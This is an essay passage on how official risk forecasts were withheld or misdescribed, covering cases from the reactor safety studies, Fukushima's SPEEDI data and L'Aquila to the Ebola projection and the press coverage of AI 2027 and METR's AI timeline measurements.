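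The update was never formally secret, as Wellock points out, but the AEC refused to give it to antinuclear groups and then to Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska. It promised Gravel a new study instead, on which its overworked staff made no progress. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue, and the AEC decided it had to release the update. WISE, an antinuclear organisation, credits the release to a freedom of information request from the Union of Concerned Scientists, and says the AEC had covered up the results for eight years because it feared opposition to new reactors.

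The AEC was in a difficult position because it had a frightening headline figure and no usable probability to put beside it. But it could have published the figure along with both attempts to estimate the probability and its staff's reasons for rejecting them. It had done something similar in 1957, when it admitted what it didn't know.

The AEC also seems to have had reasons other than uncertainty for staying silent. When the commissioners debated in January 1973 whether their next study should estimate casualties, one of them, James Ramey, joked that he was against it if it showed even one death. Wellock, the historian of the AEC's successor as regulator, has no obvious reason to discredit the AEC, yet he describes it as preoccupied with getting rid of WASH-740.

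Withholding the update also failed to achieve its purpose. Critics kept using the 1957 study, and by the time the update came out, the AEC was already facing accusations that it had stifled a dissenting staff member. The AEC had to rely on Norman Rasmussen, who was leading the unfinished Reactor Safety Study, to tell Congress that the worst case was "far from reality".

### The SPEEDI forecasts

Delay mattered much more in Japan in March 2011, when people needed a forecast within hours. The System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI) predicts how radioactive material will spread, using a national grid of squares 250 metres across. It was producing forecasts soon after the 11 March tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

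Early the next morning, the central government told people near the plant to leave but did not say which way the radiation was likely to go. Officials in the nearby town of Namie assumed that the winter wind would blow south, so they led thousands of residents north to the district of Tsushima. Onishi and Fackler (2011) report in *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril* that the evacuees stayed for three nights. Children played outside, and some parents cooked rice with water from a mountain stream. The wind was blowing straight towards them, as SPEEDI had been showing. The town's officials learned about the forecasts two months later.

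The Nuclear Safety Commission released SPEEDI data on 23 March. Goshi Hosono, who became the minister in charge of the disaster, said the authorities had not disclosed the forecasts earlier because they were incomplete and inaccurate, and that he had first seen them the day they came out (Bellona, 2011). Onishi and Fackler blame bureaucrats who wanted to avoid responsibility and criticism. They add that political leaders did not know about the system at first and later played down its data, apparently because they feared having to enlarge the evacuation zone.

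Hosono was right that the forecasts were incomplete. The accident had cut off measurements from the plant, so the system lacked data on how much radioactive material was escaping and could not calculate reliable doses. But people in Namie mainly needed to know the wind direction. A map marked "direction only, amounts unknown" would have been a better guide than the town's own guess.

Inquiries mostly agreed that the SPEEDI forecasts could have helped evacuees. A government panel said in December 2011 that using them could have prevented the confusion among evacuees, according to *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation*. The panel may have been too confident, since winds change and nobody knew when the reactors would next release radiation. In 2014 Japan's new nuclear regulator decided not to base evacuation orders on SPEEDI, for much the same reason. Even so, the forecasts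 would have given Namie a reason to avoid Tsushima.

In July 2012 the science ministry accepted part of the blame, saying that it should have considered briefing other parts of the government in the first days, but it maintained that it had followed the basic disaster plan (*Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data*). *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions*, a scathing 2012 editorial in The Japan Times, notes that the ministry's investigation found no evidence that officials had seriously considered using the forecasts to help residents escape, and could not establish whether they had discussed publishing them. It is therefore possible that nobody decided to withhold them. An emergency plan can prevent this kind of silence by naming a person who must release the forecast and setting a deadline.

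Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster* reports that public mistrust of the nuclear industry and its regulator was still high a year after the accident. The delay in releasing the SPEEDI forecasts probably contributed, but it was one of several delays. The authorities also took months to acknowledge that three reactors had melted down, so it is unclear how much of the mistrust came from withholding the forecasts.

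### The milk supply paper

Officials had a stronger reason to object to the fourth forecast because, unlike the first three, it might have been of real use to an attacker. Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford University, and his student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if a terrorist poisoned the American milk supply. They estimated that hundreds of thousands of people could be exposed, and recommended ways to make the supply safer.

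Before publishing the paper, Wein briefed senior officials from the health and homeland security departments and people from the dairy industry in the autumn of 2004. When the officials did not follow up, he assumed they had concluded that everything in the paper was already public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper on 25 May 2005. The health department intervened at the last moment, calling it a "road map for terrorists", and the journal agreed to wait, according to a Federation of American Scientists newsletter (FAS (2005)). By then journalists had copies. On 30 May, three days after the date of the department's letter, the *New York Times* printed an article by Wein that described the scenario and the large number of possible victims. The delay was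 therefore withholding the method after the main estimate had become public.

Academy and government representatives met on 7 June. The paper appeared on 28 June, about four weeks late and without substantive changes. The department still objected, but the work was not classified and the department could not stop publication. A spokesman complained that the department, not the academy, would have to deal with the consequences.

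Bruce Alberts, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, argued for printing the botulism paper in his editorial *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (2005). He said it gave terrorists nothing important that they could not already find on the web, and he thought open criticism would make the analysis more reliable. According to RCFP's *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report* (2005), he also argued that if only a small circle of officials saw the paper, many people who could use it would never hear of it. Wein added that the public could put pressure on policymakers who were slow to act.

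A respected journal that collects scattered facts in one place creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, which weakens the argument that the information is already public. Detlefsen made the related point that the danger comes from disturbed or copycat criminals at home as well as from organised terrorists. But the department's own protest drew far more attention to the paper than it would otherwise have had, and more than 500 newspapers covered the story.

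Other critics objected mainly that the forecast was wrong. In a rejoinder posted by FAS, the biological weapons specialist Milton Leitenberg and George Smith of GlobalSecurity.org called the paper a mathematical model built on a "thin supposition" about what terrorists can do. They said that no known terrorist group had the skill or equipment the model assumed. They also noted that three of its basic assumptions were each uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more, as Wein recognised. Together, these uncertainties could make the true result a billion times smaller than the forecast.

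That last figure is also an extreme case, because it is correct only if all three assumptions are wrong by the full amount in the same direction. But the objection to the headline figure is sound. The estimate assumed that an attacker had already overcome the hardest obstacles, and it gave no probability of that happening. Most newspaper readers would not have noticed this condition. When Leitenberg and Smith offered their reply to the *New York Times*, an editor told them that the opinion page did not print rebuttals.

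Secrecy had also made the forecast less accurate. About a year earlier, processors had changed how they treated milk in a way that greatly reduced the danger, but neither Wein nor the public knew. Detlefsen concedes that Wein could not have read the two most relevant studies of the toxin in milk, because they were not public. According to Fox News' *Report Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*, Alberts said the talks with the government had revealed improvements in safety, so the risk might be lower than the paper estimated. The industry could have announced earlier, without saying how, that it had reduced the risk. Consumers would have been reassured, and Wein would have known that his model was out of date.

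No such attack is publicly known to have followed. This does not prove that Alberts was right, since such attacks are extremely rare and, if Leitenberg is right, hardly anybody could have carried one out. It is fairer to judge the decision on what people knew in June 2005. By then the idea was already in the newspapers, and scientists needed to see the model to criticise it. The department would have had a better case for editing the paper if it had replied to Wein the previous autumn and named the passages that worried it. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) quotes the security analyst Elisa Harris as saying that the dispute showed the need for real guidelines.

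### Which reasons held up

Fear of misuse is the only reason in these cases that could justify withholding a sound forecast permanently, and even that reason was badly applied by the health department. Doubts about accuracy were often honest. The early Weather Bureau could not predict where a tornado would strike, which justified not naming a county, but did not justify banning the word "tornado" or telling the public nothing on days when tornadoes were clearly more likely than usual. The AEC and the Japanese authorities could have published their numbers together with their doubts. Fear of panic has the least support, although calm people can still overreact to a forecast in expensive ways.

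These verdicts come from a biased sample. We know about the four cases because the secrecy failed or ended, and successful secrecy leaves no public record. If a government hid a forecast that would have helped an attacker, the attack may never have happened and the forecast may still be secret. Suppose officials withhold 100 forecasts, 60 of them for good reasons. If 5% of those 60 become public, but 20% of the other 40 do because victims sue and parliaments investigate, the public will hear of three justified cases and eight unjustified ones. About 73% of the known cases will be unjustified, compared with 40% of all cases. The bias could also run the other way, since some unjustified secrets do harm that nobody traces back to them.

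It would help to count every decision to publish, delay or withhold, including the routine ones. Scientific journals have come closest to doing this. Campbell reports in *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals* that the American Society for Microbiology's journals gave extra review to more than 500 papers on dangerous agents and withheld none. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had handled more than 100 papers on the most dangerous class of agents, and had not delayed or altered any on security grounds until the paper on botulinum toxin in milk. These counts leave out papers that worried scientists never submitted, and no similar count exists for forecasts that governments keep to themselves.

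## Official summaries that misdescribed the forecast

Even when a forecast is published, the public may not learn what the forecasters found. Most people rely on a summary, a press release or an official's remarks rather than the technical report, and the meaning can change there, before any journalist is involved. In 1975 American regulators gave a misleading account of a study of reactor accidents, and in 2009 an Italian official did the same with an assessment of earthquake risk. An American projection of Ebola cases in 2014 was misreported in a less obvious way. Its authors stated the crucial condition, but headlines left it out.

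### One in five billion

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a believable probability for a major reactor accident, which the WASH-740 update had lacked. About 60 people worked on the study for three years. Congress abolished the AEC before they finished, and its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400.

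Rasmussen's team could not count past meltdowns, because no commercial reactor of the type they studied had melted down. So they divided the accident into smaller failures, many of which engineers had seen often enough to count. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failed system and works backwards to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could have caused the failure. An analyst can then combine the probabilities of the parts into a probability for the whole accident.

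The team estimated one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, or a 1-in-200 chance each year of a meltdown among the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. Most meltdowns would kill nobody, because the containment building and the soil beneath it would trap most of the radioactive material. The team put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at one in a million per year for all 100 reactors together.

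A short executive summary compared these results with more familiar dangers. Its authors remarked that a meteor was just as likely to hit an American population centre and kill 1,000 people. They also listed each person's yearly risk of death from various causes, including these:

| Cause | Chance of death in a year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Fires and hot substances | 1 in 25,000 |
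| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

In its press release of 30 October 1975, the NRC presented the last figure as the chance that someone living near a nuclear plant would be "fatally injured in a reactor accident".

That number counts only people who die soon after the accident. The summary's cancer figures appear several pages later. In an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, radiation would cause about 170 extra cancers a year among ten million exposed people. At that rate, about 5,100 people would get cancer over 30 years, whereas the study's other figures imply that fewer than ten would die soon after the accident. The comparisons therefore left out nearly all of the harm. The press release mentioned these illnesses only to point out that they would be hard to detect among the normal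 number. That is true of 170 cancers on top of 17,000, but it doesn't make them unimportant.

The comparisons also put calculated risks from nuclear accidents next to recorded deaths from cars and lightning. Nobody had yet died in the kind of accident the study described. In notes under the charts, the authors wrote that their nuclear probabilities could be five times too high or too low. Wellock traces the comparisons to James Ramey, the AEC commissioner who had joked about casualties and who saw the study as an opportunity for good publicity.

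### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, had misgivings about the summary and asked for a second opinion. The NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the executive summary poorly described the report it summarized. An executive summary normally tells busy decision-makers what the experts found, but they thought somebody had written this one for the public, in a "soothing tone". It was by far the most widely read part of a document nearly a foot thick. They would have preferred the NRC to publish any comparison with other risks separately.

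The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the study greatly understated the uncertainty. One reason was common cause failure, in which a single event disables several safeguards at once. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1-in-100 chance, its probability is one in a million. If there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fire that causes all three failures, the accident is about 100 times more likely.

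A serious fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama a few months before the study appeared, yet Lewis and colleagues noted that a reader would not have learnt from the study that fires were an important cause of accidents. The fire also suggested that the study overstated the risk in another respect, because it gave little credit to people's ability to improvise, as workers at the plant had done to save the reactor.

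Outside experts had seen a draft in 1974, and some of their comments should have prevented the trouble. Several asked the team to label the deaths in the charts "early fatalities", but the team did not. One reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and found 34 of them still in the final version. When asked about contaminated groundwater, the team wrote that radioactive strontium would stay well below the permitted level even in a fairly small river. Lewis and colleagues repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the permitted level.

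They had some sympathy for the staff, who received many worthless comments along with the good ones. But they also found the report so badly organised that serious reviewers struggled to follow a calculation through it, which limited the value of disclosing the method.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the findings. In a statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It ordered its staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study, who might never have seen a separate correction. Staff were to distribute further copies only with the review and the statement attached.

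The staff had meanwhile surveyed how they had used it and found only three documents that needed reconsideration, according to results that the NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) later sent to an appeal board. But most of the agency's correspondence on the subject had not properly explained the uncertainties.

A few days after the statement, Jim Lehrer repeated one of the comparisons on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, telling viewers that the study had found a serious nuclear accident about as likely as a meteor hitting a city. The comparison applied only to accidents that killed at least 1,000 people. By the study's own figures, a meltdown somewhere in the country was 5,000 times more likely. Lehrer's co-presenter, Robert MacNeil, then asked whether the review meant that nuclear power was less safe than people had thought. Harold Lewis said it meant only that they were less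 sure how safe it was.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve. Operators misunderstood the problem, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, whereas regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a later history of the episode by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the team's method as dead for the two months before the accident. Official inquiries then called for more use of it, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing and choosing what to inspect. The NRC says the method now plays a major role in regulation.

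The study's most useful result was the meltdown rate, which a reader who remembered only the meteor comparison would have missed. Wellock reports that the AEC had expected a rate of about one in a million, and that the draft's figure of one in 17,000 surprised even Rasmussen.

The accident suggests that the study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years was too low, though one accident is very little evidence about a rate. The largest American reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 300 years, so the estimate gave only about a 1.5% chance of a meltdown by then. Even if the true rate was five times higher, at the upper end of the study's stated range, the chance was about 7%. The accident was better evidence for the team's account of how accidents start.

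### L'Aquila

In early 2009, frequent small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila in central Italy. A local technician, Giuliani, added to people's fears with predictions based on radon gas, at least two of which were false alarms. On 31 March, a day after a magnitude 4.1 tremor, the head of Italy's civil protection department convened the Major Risks Commission, a panel of expert advisers. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011) quotes the commission's conclusion that there was no reason to consider a series of small tremors "a sure precursor of a strong event".

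This was correct, but residents needed to know whether a strong earthquake had become more likely. If the daily chance had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the danger would have been 100 times greater, even though the tremors would still not have been a sure precursor. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that the experts also concluded that such a swarm did not raise the risk of a major earthquake. This claim is much stronger and harder to defend, since one earthquake can trigger others.

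Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, made an even stronger claim on television, saying that scientists had told him there was "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, he recorded the interview a few hours before the meeting, but it aired afterwards, so viewers could easily take it for the meeting's conclusion.

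The idea that small tremors make a large one less likely by using up its energy is also wrong. It would take about 2,000 magnitude 4.1 earthquakes to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3. An earthquake of that size struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed more than 300 people.

Italian scientists had published a hazard map in 2004 that put L'Aquila in one of the country's most dangerous zones. One of the experts, Giulio Selvaggi, later told an appeal court that he had said this at the meeting. The map described the danger over decades, so residents could not use it to judge whether that week was worse than usual, but it did show that an official was wrong to say there was no danger.

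### The trials and the new advice

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six of the experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Press accounts often simplified the case. Mackinnon (2014) first says that the men faced jail for failing to predict the earthquake, then explains that the court had convicted them of negligently playing down the risk. The prosecution argued that 29 people had died because the official reassurance persuaded them to stay inside their homes. The trial judge wrote that the experts had taken part uncritically in a "media operation".

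In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts. It convicted De Bernardinis over only 13 of the 29 deaths and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. A year later Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

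The courts did not settle how much the reassurance changed people's behaviour. The experts' lawyers argued that nobody had shown a clear causal link between the meeting and what residents did. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that judges in a later civil case over the deaths of seven students blamed the students' own decisions. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the appeal verdict fair, but told Physics World that scientists must still take responsibility for how others communicate their findings. Ian Main, a seismologist at the University of Edinburgh, feared that the threat of prosecution would discourage honest advice.

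Main also belonged to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection, which the Italian government set up after the earthquake. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), the commission's report, said that nobody could reliably predict individual large earthquakes. But it advised the civil protection department to publish short-term probabilities continuously, even when the risk was low, so that people would know what a normal week looked like and depend less on rumours. It also recommended that an independent panel interpret the forecasts, and that officials compare costs and benefits to decide in advance which probability should trigger which action.

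Those thresholds matter because the probabilities are nearly always small. Jordan and colleagues put them below 1% a day, even after a large increase. Evacuating a city would be hard to justify at 1 in 1,000, but sleeping in the car for a night is little trouble for a family, and some people in L'Aquila would reasonably have chosen to do it.

Jordan and colleagues conceded that nobody had convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to civil protection. None of the six countries with high seismic risk that they surveyed had a complete national forecasting system, although Italy, New Zealand and the United States now have such systems. It is uncertain whether a published number would have saved anyone in 2009. Residents who saw "0.1%" on a website might have found it reassuring and gone back to bed, but they would at least have had a current figure to compare with "no danger".

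### The Ebola projection

On 23 September 2014 Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody stepped up the response and people did not change their behaviour. Because many cases went unreported, they multiplied this by 2.5 to get 1.4 million. They calculated the correction factor by comparing the number of beds in use in Liberia on a single day in August with the number their model implied.

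The *New York Times* headline was that cases could reach 1.4 million in four months. The article gave the forecast's condition near the top, but the headline left out both the condition and the correction. Without the condition, the forecast sounded like what the CDC expected. But the agency's director, Thomas Frieden, had told reporters that he thought the response would prevent the worst case.

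By the January date, officials had recorded about 19,000 cases in the two countries. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with about 28,600 recorded cases and 11,300 deaths. The 1.4 million figure includes unreported cases, so critics who compare it with these totals exaggerate the error. The fair comparison is between the forecast of 550,000 cases and the 19,000 recorded, which is still a 29-fold difference.

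Much of that difference comes from projecting rapid growth so far ahead. Cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over 120 days, doubling every 20 days multiplies the total by 64, and doubling every 15 days multiplies it by 256. A World Health Organization team that published on the same day looked only about six weeks ahead. It projected more than 20,000 cases in the three countries by early November if control measures stayed the same, and officials recorded about 13,000.

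Defenders of the CDC projection say it frightened governments into acting and so became a self-defeating forecast. The argument has some merit, because Meltzer and colleagues also gave governments a target and a reason to hurry. They calculated that the epidemic would die out once about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone, and that waiting another month to start would multiply the peak number of daily cases by about two and a half.

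But a week before the projection came out, President Obama had announced a plan to send about 3,000 troops and build treatment units, so its publication cannot have prompted that decision, although officials may have seen early results. Most of the units that the American military built in Liberia never treated an Ebola patient, because cases had fallen by the time they opened. Liberians had started to bury the dead more safely and avoid contact with the sick, which also meant that the projection's condition no longer held. It is also unclear what anyone gained by leaving the condition out, since donors would probably have found "1.4 million unless we act" just as alarming.

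### Where each message went wrong

A fact-checker could have compared every line of the reactor summary with the full study and found little to correct. The summary took its numbers from the study but misled readers by using early deaths in its comparisons and reporting the cancers elsewhere. To catch this, a reviewer would have to ask people what they believed after reading the summary, then compare their answers with the study.

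De Bernardinis's statement was false. The hazard map contradicted it, but residents had no published short-term forecast to check it against. The experts could have released a written conclusion as soon as the meeting ended, and one of them could have corrected the interview that evening. Speed mattered more than thoroughness because the earthquake came six days later. The NRC took more than three years to disown its summary. That was slow even for a debate about power stations, and in L'Aquila a correction after a similar delay would have been useless.

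The Ebola paper put the condition in the same sentence as the number, but the condition was still dropped. Its authors might have done better to announce two outcomes together: 1.4 million cases if nothing changed, and an epidemic in decline if 70% of patients got safe care. A headline writer could still have used only the 1.4 million figure, but would have had to ignore half of the announcement.

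Two of these errors made people feel too safe and one made them too frightened, so officials don't always distort forecasts in the same direction. The cases show that even a careful forecast can be badly summarized. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens because, like the known cases of secrecy, they are a biased sample. To estimate the rate, researchers could take a random sample of official forecasts and have independent readers compare each summary with the full report, counting the conditions and harms left out and the ranges narrowed.

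## AI forecasts and how the press reported them

In the reactor and earthquake cases, officials gave the public a poor account of what experts had found. *AI 2027*, the best-known AI forecast, gave the public the forecasters' own account, but many readers took the year in its title for the prediction.

### What the authors published in April 2025

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", that forecast the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later helped write AI 2027, judges it mostly right in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), though he lists some misses. For example, Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in 2022. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel he had promised.

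In the sequel, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, so each generation helps build a better one. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and an arms race follows. The story has two endings, and in the bleaker one AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

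The story came with research supplements. The one on timelines contained the two models that gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. The forecasting company FutureSearch helped write that supplement, but later recalled that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected (FutureSearch, 2025).

The main authors' median forecasts were also later than the year in the title. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. The title used the modal year, 2027, which had also been Kokotajlo's median when the team began its first draft in January 2024. He moved to 2028 only two months before publication. Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

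A scenario has to put its events in some year, and the most likely one is a natural choice. But for a technology that could arrive soon or take decades, the most likely year usually comes well before the median, because the small chance of a very late arrival makes the median later without changing the most likely year. Lifland's later forecast for automated coding was lopsided in this way, with a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

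### How the press reported a delay

At the end of 2025 the group released a new model, and newspapers reported that it had pushed back its predictions. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his mind. Outlets abroad picked up *The Guardian*'s story. In Croatia, tportal ran the headline *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("AI apocalypse postponed?"). In Bulgaria, Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* reported that AI would probably write code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

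In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed errors in the English-language articles. Three implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old modal year with a date from the new model, and *The Washington Post* also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. Four mistook the date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the site defaulted to the settings of Lifland, who expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo.

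All these errors made the delay look bigger. The 2034 date, which seems to have come from Lifland's settings, is seven years after the year in the title. If the earlier forecasts are taken to mean the middle of the year, Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's by about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035.

A careful reader could have found the problem in the articles, because the Croatian and Bulgarian versions both reported that the authors had called 2027 their most likely date and both quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines were already longer than that when it published. As with the Ebola projection, the qualification appeared in the text but not in the headline.

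The group also published the history of both authors' medians for AGI, which puts the delay in proportion:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

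The 2018 figure is a rough conversion from a 30% chance by 2040. Even so, Kokotajlo brought his median forward by about four decades before pushing it back by about three and a half years. The gap between the two men's forecasts narrowed from 31 years in 2021 to four years by January 2026.

The group admitted that its medians had been hard to find. It also added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the model's website. The site had always had a note in its top left corner saying that the dates were for Lifland's settings, but journalists evidently did not read it or did not see why it mattered.

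In 2025 a critic had published a long dissection of the authors' timelines model. Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up. The authors also made the more serious admission that a graph they had used to present their forecast did not represent their model. Readers who trust such a graph have no reason to look further, so the error is harder to catch than a journalist's confusion of a mode with a median, which can be corrected by looking up the right number.

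### The forecasts during 2026

The forecasts soon moved the other way. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030 and their colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues also compared the 2025 scenario with events and found that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

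Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved by about two years between January and August. A hurried reader could repeat the January mistake and see a change of three years by comparing his January median for AGI (December 2030) with his August median for automated coding (November 2027).

Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, they estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

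Five days later the AI Futures Project announced that everyone who wrote its update now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They also gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

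Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given so large an effect by November a chance of less than 4%. They looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion. They also took only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman researcher. That method relies on unusual simulations from a model that had just failed a test. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 and are probably a better guide, although some also used figures from Anthropic.

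Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people went on to read too much into them. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. People who expect AGI to take decades often accept that AI may automate AI research, but think mastering other work will need data and experience that AI can't collect quickly. METR's report has no evidence on that point. Tadepalli also suspects the large amount of computing power available for experiments caused much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz is closer to the group's view, but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

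The forecasters published their reasoning in detail, but Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative from their largest single source. Outsiders therefore cannot determine how strong the new evidence is.

The group also chose a blunt title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text gives a probability and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the title omits both. If a newspaper had written that headline in January, the group could fairly have added it to its list of errors.

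Some of the press did better this time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opened with alarming quotations, including one from Kokotajlo, but said that predictions of disaster within months were outliers and that many of the premises were hotly contested. It also explained that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, and quoted a sceptic who thought too much was missing.

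### METR's time horizon graph

The AI Futures Project originally used another METR product, the "time horizon" graph, to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. One writer has called the graph the most important chart in the world. It plots AI models by release date and rises steeply, but many people who share it misunderstand the vertical axis.

The axis shows task length, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the time for tasks where it has no reliable human result. Each AI model tries the same tasks several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

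In a technical note, METR (2026) gives a model's chance of success on a task as σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the number of hours the task takes a person and h is the model's horizon in hours. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the chance is exactly 50%.

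A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours, but it is commonly misread as five hours of independent work by the AI. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so it may finish a five-hour task in about an hour. An agent might also run all night on easy jobs without having a long horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

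A model with a two-hour horizon can't reliably do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who didn't know which tasks were which would have to check all of the model's work.

In January 2026 METR published a note on the graph's limitations by one of its main authors, who thought many people overstated the graph's precision. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was nearer three and a half hours or six and a half. Horizons also vary by subject: they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software,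 and one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

The people METR hires are also new to each task. An experienced employee who knew the project would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't amount to a day of that employee's work. Very long horizons are even harder to interpret, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long projects need people to work together.

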